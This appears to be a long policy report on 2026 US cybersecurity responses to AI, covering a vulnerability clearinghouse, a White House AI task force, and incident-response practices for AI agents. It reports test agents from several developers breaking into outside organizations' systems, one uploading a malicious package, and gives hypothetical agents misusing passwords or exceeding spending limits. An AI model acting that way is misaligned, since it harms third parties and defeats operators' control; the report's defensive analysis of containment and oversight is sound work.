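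It is unclear how Gold Eagle protects what companies submit. A list of unrepaired flaws is very useful to an attacker, and in July officials were still building a system to distribute the information without leaks. The NSA, which helped set up the clearinghouse, also uses software flaws to spy on foreign networks. The order doesn't restrict what the NSA may do with a flaw before it is repaired.

A senior White House official said in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the 2015 sharing law, which Congress has since extended only to December 11. A cybersecurity lawyer warned in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) that even with the law in force, reporting a flaw could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits.

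The 2015 law addresses only part of this concern. It protects sharing, but not a bank that reports a flaw in its own system, leaves it unfixed for months and then loses customers' data. The report could then help show that the bank knew about the flaw. Banks may be especially wary because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is also part of the Treasury.

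Shane Barney, a former federal security official now at Keeper Security, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies need clearer protection, especially when they report flaws that have no patch yet. Wiley suggests that participation agreements could provide some of that protection. However, a contract between the government and a bank would not stop the bank's customers from suing.

The launch statement gives no figures on results. In August, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, urged the government to record a baseline, warning that otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped". Useful measures would include the time from report to patch and the share of operators that install the patch. The number of reports received would be a poor measure, since AI can produce as many as anyone wants.

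### Experts' doubts and the benefits they concede

One month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive asked several specialists what they expected. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security company Corridor, saw "no need for the government to step in". He would rather rebuild CISA, which Congress assigned to warn people about flaws. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security company Chainguard, thought the government had an important role in telling people about flaws and what they could do about them.

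They were skeptical about scanning. Moussouris said Gold Eagle can prevent duplicate work only among its own participants, while outside researchers will keep scanning what they like and reporting directly to maintainers. She thought it more realistic to stop federal agencies from duplicating each other's scans. Lorenc thought the worry about false reports was somewhat outdated, because companies have become much better at telling real flaws from AI's mistakes. If he is right, fixing flaws is now a bigger bottleneck than checking reports.

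Capacity is a more serious problem. The CERT Coordination Center doesn't have funding for enough analysts, according to Moussouris, and reports could wait weeks or months for review. AI can sort the reports, but someone still has to persuade a manufacturer to act on them. Moussouris also said that researchers and vendors have trusted the center for decades and have working relationships with CISA, while the Treasury has neither that trust nor those relationships. The administration's choice of the Treasury makes some sense, since large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos.

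Gold Eagle also has private competitors. The Linux Foundation's Akrites coordinates reports about open-source software, Chainguard's Athena does similar work, and IBM and Red Hat sell repairs through Lightwell. Luta Security argued that another organization doesn't necessarily reduce duplication. Lorenc has an interest because Chainguard runs Athena, but he expects the projects to cooperate and agree on whom to tell first. Until they do, a company that finds a flaw may have to report it in several places, or may choose to report it in only one.

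The specialists conceded that the government, unlike private projects, knows which sectors foreign hackers and criminal gangs are targeting and can use this to decide which flaws need repair first. When someone writes a patch for an old version of a program that its makers no longer support, Gold Eagle could tell other users about the patch. This would be especially helpful for infrastructure, where old software is common. Moussouris said that confirming reports, removing duplicates and sending repairs to everyone affected would have "real value" if the government did it well. Bob Costello, formerly CISA's chief information officer, expects small operators to benefit most because they can't find flaws on their own.

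### Equipment that cannot be patched quickly

Finding flaws faster helps operators only if they can act on them, and patches for operational technology (OT) often take months. Some OT is custom-made, and its manufacturer may no longer exist.

Publishing a patch can increase the danger for a plant that has to wait to install it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program and work out the flaw from what changed. If that takes them an hour and the plant's next outage is six months away, the plant is exposed to a known flaw for those six months. Leaving the flaw unpatched would not remove the danger, because attackers with their own AI models may find it anyway. But the faster Gold Eagle gets patches published, the more often plants will be exposed to known flaws while they wait for an outage.

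Operators usually respond by making the flaw harder to reach. A specialist quoted by Enterprise Security Tech put segmenting the network ahead of patching for systems that operators cannot maintain in the normal way. The water utility could disconnect its pump monitors from the internet, allow connections from only one computer, or turn off the function that contains the flaw. Each option is faster than waiting for an outage to install the patch, but an engineer has to check that it won't interfere with the pumps.

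Gold Eagle would therefore be most useful to OT operators if each warning included a measure they could take without a patch. It cannot decide for them how urgent that measure is. Luta Security argues that no single order of repairs will always be right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. A flaw that lets someone restart a device remotely is a nuisance in an office printer but could be fatal in a ventilator. Claroty, which sells security for industrial systems, also says repairs must take account of each site's operations, though it still expects national coordination to be Gold Eagle's main benefit.

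### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced a White House task force on AI, the "Super Intelligence Force". According to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026), the task force would "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with infrastructure organizations, AI companies and civil society. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Two of the other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense.

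The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. That period ends around February 12, 2027. The task force also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of AI models.

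So far the task force has put more pressure on AI companies than on operators. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Michael is to build a system through which AI laboratories warn the government early about break-ins, jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and other problems. The task force's leaders told the companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". But the White House said the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules, and Trump called the accord that AI executives signed in September "morally binding". It is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late.

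On November 12 the task force discussed how to encourage operators in banking, energy and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which cited Reuters. These reports could help the government connect similar attacks in different sectors and show AI companies how people misuse their models. But operators usually know CISA better than they know an intelligence director.

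### Why CISA's absence matters

CISA was missing from the announcement and from public discussion of the task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said that without the agency, the group could have trouble working with operators. CISA has contacts at water utilities and knows what industrial controllers can tolerate. The task force's leaders oversee intelligence, consumer protection and defense research, which are useful for dealing with AI companies but less useful for advising the operators of a pumping station.

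An operator that sent details of an attack to the director of national intelligence instead of to DHS would probably lose its protection from lawsuits under the 2015 sharing law. The task force could avoid this by asking operators to report to CISA and having CISA pass the information on.

The administration presents the task force as a coordinator that will reach out to many groups. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists infrastructure providers, consumers and religious organizations among them. Clayton and Cairncross, whose office works with infrastructure sectors, lead a working group on the September accord. CISA still helps to run Gold Eagle and may also advise the task force in private. An intelligence director can contribute early knowledge of foreign hackers' plans, which CISA cannot easily get.

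CISA's weakness may partly explain why the White House gave the work to others. In May, before the order, an industry source told Axios that staff cuts had made it harder to know whom to share threat information with (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). In November, McKay (2026) reported in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* that the agency had also scaled back its help to operators. Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, security chief of the software company Palantir, to lead CISA. A new director could regain some of the agency's influence in the White House, but would need staff to restore its services.

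### A proposal to make AI its own sector

AI is not one of the government's 16 critical infrastructure sectors. In August, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed adding it, with CISA as the lead agency. According to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), the sector would consist of organizations and facilities whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy or run AI systems. It would include the most advanced models, data centers and specialized chips.

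In their proposal, Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov argue that many public and private services depend on a few models, so one attack could disrupt several sectors at once. If a bank, a hospital and a power company all rent agents built on the same model, an attack on the model's developer could stop all three agents or change how they behave. Data centers can also be attacked, as when Iranian drones struck some of Amazon's in the past year.

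Designation would give AI companies priority for federal help, often free, such as threat intelligence and support during an incident. It would not by itself impose security rules on them. For operators, the main benefit might be a regular forum where they could bring problems to the developers of the models they rent. That forum could also host the planned AI-ISAC.

Maksimov prefers CISA because it already leads work with eight sectors and handles problems that cross between them. But CISA is short of staff, and a new sector would add some of the world's richest companies to its responsibilities. Unless Congress also provided money, small utilities could get even less attention. The companies' wealth weakens the case for giving them free services, but not the case for including them, since an attack on them could harm their customers.

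Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, expects the most advanced models to count as critical infrastructure eventually, either in a new sector or in an existing one such as information technology. Using an existing sector would be quicker and would avoid disputes over whether a cloud data center belongs to AI or to computing in general. Hayden also said that the space and cloud industries have asked for the same status, and he predicted that agencies would fight over which of them should lead. The Commerce and Treasury Departments already have large roles in AI policy, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). The task force announced in October has since become another contender.

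## AI agents that left their test environments, and the response practices of October 2026

Making AI a critical infrastructure sector would give AI developers federal help when someone attacks them. But in summer 2026, agents that developers were testing broke into other organizations' systems. Three US agencies responded in October with ten voluntary practices for handling such events, and members of Congress have announced at least five bills.

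### Who was affected and when they found out

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The breach prompted one of the House bills, according to Sabin's *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (2026). Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models between July 30 and September 9. Its review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), reports that one model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. A Meta model entered one outside company's systems, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems, according to the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

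The slowest known warning went to Australia. In June, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the government's social services agency, and OpenAI learned of the breach in August. Johnson (2026) reports in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company did not notify him until September 10, when it wrote to a general government inbox. That was at least 72 days after the breach and at least 10 days after OpenAI learned of it. By comparison, Australian infrastructure operators have at most 72 hours to report a cyber incident to their government.

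Outsiders know little about how most of the break-ins were discovered, because the AI companies largely control the investigations and what the public hears. Many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). This is a guess, but it suggests that the companies' monitoring was too weak to rule out such a number.

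### How a control incident differs from a cyberattack

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA on October 16, 2026, distinguishes cybersecurity incidents from control incidents by the AI system's role. A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, whereas an AI system is the source of a control incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company without anyone directing it to.

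A control incident is a significant breach of the operator's limits that nobody told the agent to commit. The operator here is whoever runs the agent, including a developer during a test. An incident can happen in development, testing or ordinary use, and it doesn't have to affect an outsider.

The limits can be implicit, which matters for the summer break-ins. Anthropic's models had been instructed to hack and told that the setting was a simulation. Nobody had asked them to attack real outsiders, so the attacks arguably exceeded the task's implied scope. But two companies could easily disagree about what a task implies, and then count the same event differently.

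Hijacking doesn't count, whether the attacker uses a planted instruction or a weakness that someone deliberately built into the model. Here is how the definitions might apply to the water utility's maintenance agent:

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent uses an engineer's password to get around a locked account | Yes | Yes |
| Agent emails out the network plans because of a hidden instruction in a manual | No | Yes |
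| Agent buys a $40,000 pump despite a $5,000 limit in its instructions | Yes | Probably not |
| Agent tries the engineer's password, but the system rejects it | Near-miss | Possibly |
| Agent schedules the wrong pump for repair, within its permissions | No | No |

A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Near-misses are worth recording because they are more common than incidents when controls work. If the utility's systems block 19 of 20 attempts to use someone else's password, a log of incidents alone would contain one event instead of 20.

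The last event in the table could still cut off a district's water, so the utility needs to handle ordinary mistakes by agents under its existing safety procedures.

Classifying an event can also take days. The engineer on duty sees only that the agent is using the wrong login, and someone has to review everything the agent read beforehand to rule out a hijacking. The first steps should therefore be the same whether or not the agent was hijacked, and the utility can decide later which definition applies.

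### From the May workshop to the ten practices

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to include AI in the standards and equipment of incident response teams, including the "fly-away kits" they take to a site. NIST held a workshop on this on May 14, 2026. The slides *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) propose two categories of incident, attacks on AI systems and harm from the misuse or malfunction of AI. The second includes failures in critical infrastructure and criminals' use of AI to attack others. The October definition of a control incident is much narrower. It excludes a criminal's agent that attacks a utility on command, because the agent is doing as instructed.

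*Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a NIST bulletin of November 2, reports that more than 400 people took part in the workshop. NIST's plans after the workshop include updating its general guidance on cyber incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. So who should do what when a rented agent goes wrong was still unsettled two weeks after the ten practices appeared.

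The practices fall into five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and install technical controls<br>2. Get the organization and its staff ready |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Check and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyze evidence<br>6. Limit and shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting |
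| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify the government<br>10. Share information publicly |

The practices are mainly for organizations that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision, and "may also apply" to those that deploy such agents. Four days later, NSA (2026) urged all organizations that use AI to adopt them. An operator should choose among the practices rather than adopt them all, because some are based on the assumption that stopping an agent harms nobody.

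Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, thinks few organizations have updated their response plans for AI incidents, though many have well-tested plans for ordinary cyberattacks. In *Thought for the week*, Hengesbaugh (2026) recommends starting with a framework from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. The article gives no survey figures, and Baker McKenzie advises clients on such plans, but the claim is plausible given how new agents are.

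### Preparing for an incident

Besides least privilege and restricted network access, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend instructions that clearly state an agent's task and its limits. They also want a fast way to block, contain or terminate the agent, and a control policy that sets out the response to particular situations, with software to enforce it automatically. For the water utility, part of such a policy might look like this:

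| What the agent does | Automatic response | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a record unrelated to its task | Refuse and log the request | The agent's owner, the next day |
| Tries another person's login | Suspend the agent's account and copy its logs | The engineer on duty, immediately |
| Sends a command to a pump controller | Block the command and leave the controller as it was | The control-room supervisor, immediately |

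The agencies advise organizations to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit" weaknesses and faulty settings. A developer can respond by tightening the test environment, but a plant operator can't fix every old controller that executes any command it receives, so keeping agents off the controllers' network is safer.

Operators need to change two other controls before adopting them. The first is "single-use infrastructure", in which an organization runs each task on a new virtual computer and deletes that computer afterward. This works well for an agent that sorts invoices, but a plant can't discard its controllers. Even for office tasks, the utility has to copy the logs elsewhere before it deletes the machine, or it will destroy evidence.

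The other is to test the controls by having people and AI attack them. The agencies would use AI for this only where stray actions could not harm critical systems. A utility could therefore run AI attacks on a simulation or spare equipment, but not on the live plant. The agencies list AI testing of critical systems as an area that needs more work.

Organizations should also decide in advance how to recognize an incident and rate its severity. The agencies name two factors, the agent's actions and their effect on systems, but leave a full scoring method for later. An operator could add a third factor, the time left before physical harm. An agent that has changed a chlorine setpoint may need a faster response than one that has copied a thousand invoices, because the treated water is already on its way to customers.

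### Drills

A plan that nobody has practiced may fail because of something as simple as an old phone number, so the agencies recommend drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. These drills can be short. At the May workshop, In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, presented a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting.

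Google said that in a crisis, one group holds all the information about the incident, runs the communication channels, keeps a single live document and notifies executives. At a small utility, one person could run the plant while another deals with the agent. If one person has to do both, running the plant should come first.

A drill for the water utility could begin at 2 a.m., when the maintenance agent logs in as an engineer:

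1. The engineer on duty has to find out who can suspend the agent, and do it on a test system.
2. The agent's vendor doesn't answer the phone.
3. Staff discover that the agent has scheduled a valve to open at 3 a.m.
4. A neighboring utility calls to report a login from the same agent.
5. The manager has to decide whom to warn before morning.

The utility should time each step. If it takes 50 minutes to find the person with the right access, more staff need that access. The utility should also run the plant for a full shift without the agent to check whether staff still know how to do its job.

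### Keeping the evidence

To reconstruct what the agent did and why, investigators need its instructions, its memory and the exact version of the model, as well as logs of what it read, which tools it used and what it was allowed to do. At a plant, they also need readings from instruments that the agent could not alter. These records would supplement the usual network and login logs. NIST (2025) revised the general incident guidance on which the October practices build.

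A utility that rents an agent doesn't hold all of these records. The vendor may have the tool records, and the developer may have the model's input and output. Either could routinely delete its records before the utility asks for them, so a contract should require both to preserve them as soon as the utility reports a problem.

Victims also need logs that go back far enough to cover the breach. The Australian government received its warning at least 72 days after the breach, so an organization that kept access logs for only 60 days would already have deleted the ones it needed. EU law will require those who deploy high-risk AI systems to keep logs for six months, which would have been enough.

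Staff can ask the agent why it acted as it did, but they should check its answer against the records.

### Stopping an agent safely

According to Johnson, the agencies encourage AI companies to write shutdown policies for when to take a model or test offline. A developer who stops a test loses some time and computing power, but an abrupt stop in OT can itself cause harm.

Suppose a utility ignores the advice to keep agents away from equipment and lets one drain a storage tank for cleaning. The water is 5 meters deep and falls by half a meter an hour. The agent is supposed to close the drain valve after six hours, leaving 2 meters as a reserve for firefighting. Three hours in, the agent does something alarming elsewhere, and a security program terminates it, so the valve stays open. The reserve starts to drain three hours later, and the tank is empty four hours after that.

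Slamming the valve shut could be dangerous too, because suddenly stopping the flow in a long pipe causes a surge of pressure that can burst it. The utility needs a sequence that deals with the process before it deals with the agent's program:

1. Block all new commands from the agent at the gateway between it and the plant, but keep readings flowing to the control room.
2. Give control to the existing controller or a person, who brings the equipment to a safe state chosen in advance. Here, that means closing the valve slowly.
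3. Cancel any commands the agent has scheduled.
4. Copy the agent's memory and logs.
5. Terminate the agent and cancel its credentials.

If an agent that only handles email is leaking data, staff can go straight to the last step, even if some evidence is lost. In a plant, automatic termination is safe only if no process depends on the agent. The utility can check this by switching the agent off at a quiet time, with staff standing by at the equipment.

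The gateway also has to sit between the agent and the plant, so that blocking traffic isolates the agent. If it sits between the controllers and the pumps, blocking traffic could leave the pumps without control.

The Japanese government's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that organizations unable to tell how far an AI incident reaches may suspend entire systems unnecessarily. A hospital that can't tell which records an agent changed might shut down its whole records system, harming patients. Good logs and a separate account for each agent make a smaller shutdown possible.

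The agencies want executives more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. That is sensible for a restart, but for a pause, an operator should let the engineer on duty block an agent's commands without asking anyone, because waiting to reach an executive could do more harm than an unnecessary interruption.

### Deciding to restart

The seventh practice is to verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work. If the maintenance agent used an engineer's password, the utility should remove the agent's access to stored passwords, change any it may have seen, and check other agents built on the same model. Adding an instruction that forbids using an engineer's password would not be enough, since the agent had already ignored one limit. The utility can then repeat the original task many times in a test system and bring the agent back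 with fewer permissions.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, applies a similar idea to developers. The company thinks structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior. It hopes this documentation will develop into "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, but admits that AI is harder to analyze rigorously. A utility could write a one-page version that records what happened, what has changed, how staff tested the change and who accepts the remaining risk.

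A manager who misses the savings from the agent will want to restart it early, so the person who signs that page should also be responsible for the plant's safety.

### Notice to victims, government and the public

The victim should hear about a break-in first, because the agent or someone who finds what it left behind might still have access. A useful warning gives the time of the break-in, the accounts and addresses involved, the data the agent reached, and the name of a person who can answer questions. The sender should also call to confirm that someone has read it.

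NIST, NSA and CISA advise organizations that run agents to set up a channel for reports from affected outsiders. Infrastructure operators, as potential victims, also need a channel so that others can warn them. A security contact on their website that someone also checks on weekends costs almost nothing.

Notifying the government is voluntary under the October practices. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposed a stricter system, in which a developer would have to write a "national security case" for each frontier model before releasing it. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency could coordinate containment and demand information about the cause.

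The definition is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to suffer harm first. But a developer that claimed little in its case would have few incidents to report, so the government would have to require certain claims. A rule limited to released models could also miss models still in testing. The US incident-reporting law, once its rule is final, will mostly require the organization that suffers an incident to report it, although after a break-in by a test agent, the developer may be the only one that knows about it.

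The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. The Forum, an industry group of AI developers, describes sharing as a continuous exchange among companies, researchers and governments so that all of them learn. Reporting is a formal notice to an authority about an event that meets set criteria. A developer could share information regularly and still not report a particular break-in to any authority.

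Public disclosure can usually wait until victims have fixed the vulnerability, because the details may help other attackers, but an operator whose service has failed needs to talk to its customers sooner. In September, CISA, the FBI and foreign partners issued advice on communicating during IT and OT outages (Edwards, 2026, *CISA, Partners Issue Guidance on Outage Communications*).

### The objection that victims are left out

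In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (December 3, 2026), Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objected that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". Parnes has a commercial interest, since Mitiga helps organizations respond to break-ins. But the criticism fits the document, which is written for organizations that run agents. Only the eighth practice is mainly about the people an agent harms, and its instructions are for the agent's operator.

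One reply is that a victim should take the same first steps whoever the intruder is, which are to close the entry point, change passwords and save the logs. NIST's general guidance already covers these steps. A channel for outside reports would also help victims, if developers set one up and respond to the reports.

Some problems are specific to agents, however. A victim may not realize that the intruder is an agent. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports that several US banks have said they can't tell whether an agent in a customer's account is rogue or working for the customer. Victims of a test agent, unlike victims of criminals, can call the company running it and have it stopped, but they need to know which company that is and whom to call.

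The agencies could fill much of this gap with a supplement of a few pages for victims. It could tell them to ask the developer to confirm that the agent has stopped, provide a full record of what it did on their systems, return or delete any copied data, and list the passwords the agent saw. Victims would still have no power to make a developer comply.

### Testimony and the proposed investigative board

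In early December, Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, cited three recent cyber incidents and a technology outage before two House Oversight subcommittees and called on Congress to "shore up our institutions" (Leiserson, 2026, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*). More than a year earlier, RAND researchers Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that failures of advanced AI could disrupt essential services, and had recommended comprehensive emergency response protocols. The October practices partly address these concerns, but they don't add staff at CISA or anywhere else.

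Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, proposed a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations in September. It would examine hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. According to Johnson, the president would appoint its five members for five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three could belong to one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers and forensic specialists. It would also study near-misses, weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in regulation.

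Markey argues that the public is learning about the break-ins "piecemeal" from companies that have little incentive to disclose their failures. AI companies let outside groups such as METR and Redwood Research examine their models, but set the scope, terms and timing themselves. Critics also ask why Anthropic and OpenAI rely on these small research groups instead of established incident response firms. An investigation of an agent's break-in probably needs both kinds of expertise. The October practices encourage developers to work with independent auditors, but developers can decline.

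DHS's Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major cyberattacks from 2022 until the administration dismissed its members in January 2025. It could not subpoena testimony, so it depended on companies' cooperation. It was also easy to abolish because Congress had not created it.

Companies may worry that anything they tell a board will end up in a lawsuit. Markey's bill partly addresses this concern, because the board would not assign legal fault or liability and would work separately from regulators. Federal law goes further for the board that investigates plane crashes, barring plaintiffs from using its reports as evidence in damages suits. Similar protection might make AI companies more candid, but would also make it harder for victims to recover their losses.

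The board's narrow scope is a more serious weakness. The slowest known warning of the summer might fall outside its main task, because the Australian portal is not a US federal system and is probably not US critical infrastructure. Hugging Face would count as critical infrastructure only if the board treated it as part of the information technology sector. A board that could investigate any serious break-in by an agent developed in the US would be more useful, since the same agent might enter a utility next.

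In November, lawmakers from both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that lawmakers also want safeguards for federal agencies' AI agents and closer coordination between CISA and technology providers.

The other bills aim to prevent or punish break-ins. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler propose security standards for companies. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy propose making both developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Liability would give companies a strong reason to contain their agents, but also a reason to tell investigators less. A water utility could be liable if a court decided that the utility, not its vendor, was operating a rented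 agent that broke into someone else's system.

A House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). If hundreds of operators ran agents built on the same model, such an order could stop all of those agents at once. The government would need to give operators time to return to manual or conventional control, unless the agents themselves were the more immediate danger. Congress has until early January 2027 to pass this or any other pending bill, after which sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

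## Attacks by AI agents on infrastructure, autumn 2026

By August 2026, attackers were deliberately using AI agents to break into organizations, whereas nobody had told the agents that escaped that summer to attack outsiders. The attackers used agentic offensive frameworks, software in which AI agents automate the stages of a break-in. The best known is ARTEX, an open-source program whose developer said it was for authorized security testing.

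### What the agencies disclosed

In its alert of November 30, CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving these frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organizations. It named ARTEX and four similar tools. It did not name victims, count the incidents or list technical indicators such as malicious addresses, although it linked to an FBI notice on ARTEX.

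The FBI published that notice, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), on November 13. It lists energy, health care, finance and telecommunications among the sectors attacked and describes two campaigns. In one, attackers stole the personal data of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In the other, a compromise affecting customers of a ConnectWise backup service gave attackers access to more than 2,250 other customer environments. However, *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, the FBI's guide for operators, states that attackers only "attempted to sign in" to those environments, which would be far less serious.

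The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning of December 5, covers AI-enabled campaigns against several infrastructure sectors since at least October. The FBI updated the technical indicators from its November notice and listed 102 internet addresses, but it named no victims and gave no incident count, as ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) points out. There are good reasons not to name a victim that is still repairing its systems, but a total would expose nobody. Without one, operators can't tell even roughly how many incidents CISA dealt with.

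In the news report *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*, Otto (2026) reports links between ARTEX and breaches at the CIA, the Treasury and the nonprofit College Board. Switzerland confirmed its first attacks by AI agents on companies and critical infrastructure in late November, according to Constantin (2026), in *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices*. Canada's government found intruders in its networks who appeared to be using AI, and warned that some public web pages might go offline during repairs (The Straits Times, 2026, *Canada detects AI-enabled cyber intrusion, may take public websites offline*).

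There is less evidence about attacks on physical equipment. In September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned that attackers were using AI to find and attack industrial control systems connected to the internet. The campaign affected energy, water, chemical and food facilities, among others, according to the agency's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026). The agency's summary of the campaign mentions no physical damage.

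### How large the increase was

In the blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for later, according to Faisal (2026), *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*.

The number of ARTEX installations visible on the internet has also grown. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 between June 1 and November 24. Some belong to researchers and security testers, so the count measures the tool's spread, not the number of attacks.

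The NCSC's account and the tool's spread both suggest that attacks increased, but neither shows how much they increased for power or water companies. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* forecast that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, which looks too optimistic given what the US, Canada and Switzerland have already reported.

### Whether only speed and scale are new

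CISA's central finding is that the frameworks let attackers work faster and against more organizations, but do not change their methods or the weaknesses they target. The NCSC and the Canadian agency reached the same conclusion separately. If the agencies are right, operators don't need a new kind of defense, and most of the damage happens because operators have put off taking precautions.

The evidence on how quickly these attacks happen is weaker than the agencies' wording suggests. They most often repeat that some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI took this figure from other organizations' reporting, and Otto notes that the bureau did not say how common such speed was. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Agentic artificial intelligence is accelerating cyber attacks* (2026) gives the same figure for one group's attacks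 on cloud systems, so several official warnings may rest on the same few cases.

Break-ins were already fast before ARTEX existed. The FBI's guide quotes one security company's finding that criminals in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move beyond the first computer they reached. Another company found that the fastest quarter of intruders it investigated that year stole data within 72 minutes. The biggest change agents have made is probably to the number of targets a small group can attack at once. This matters a good deal to a rural water utility, which a human attacker might have considered too small to bother with.

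The agencies' finding may not hold for long. In a May 2026 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues argued that older automated attacks repeat the same steps everywhere, so one patch or one shared description can stop them all. An agent that adapts to each target would remove that advantage. The Canadian agency says the current attacks are noisy enough for skilled defenders to notice, but expects them to become more selective and harder to detect.

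It also says that people still choose the targets, but there is at least one exception. UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* reports that on July 30 the security company Palo Alto Networks described a campaign in which an agent picked new targets on its own after a single instruction from the attacker.

### Patching when attackers need minutes

Attackers start scanning for a newly announced flaw within 15 minutes, according to research quoted in the FBI's guide. CISA's directive BOD 26-04 gives federal agencies three days to fix the most urgent flaws. A power plant can't install an update before the scanning starts, so its operator has to make the system harder to reach first and install the update later.

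Deadlines still help with old flaws, which are the ones the NCSC saw attackers use. If a utility fixes a year-old flaw this week, an agent can't use it next week, however fast the agent works.

The number of updates may become a bigger problem than the deadlines. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovers long-hidden flaws, according to The Record. If 30 updates arrive at once, a utility that can test five a week will need six weeks to test them all, so the order in which it tests them matters.

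The FBI advises first fixing weaknesses on a path to critical systems, because agents quickly combine several minor ones. A schedule that rates each flaw separately can miss these combinations. For example, an old supplier portal, a reused password and an account with too many permissions might each look unimportant, but together they could let an agent reach the control room.

### Containment and staffing

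Suppose an attacker's agent gets into a water utility's office network at 2:00 a.m. and moves to a second computer 29 minutes later. Security software raises an alert at 2:05. The engineer on call logs in at 2:25 and phones a manager for permission to disable the account the agent is using. The manager calls back at 2:50, when the agent has been on the second computer for 21 minutes. If the software is allowed to disable the account without approval, it can do so at 2:05, and the engineer reviews the decision afterward.

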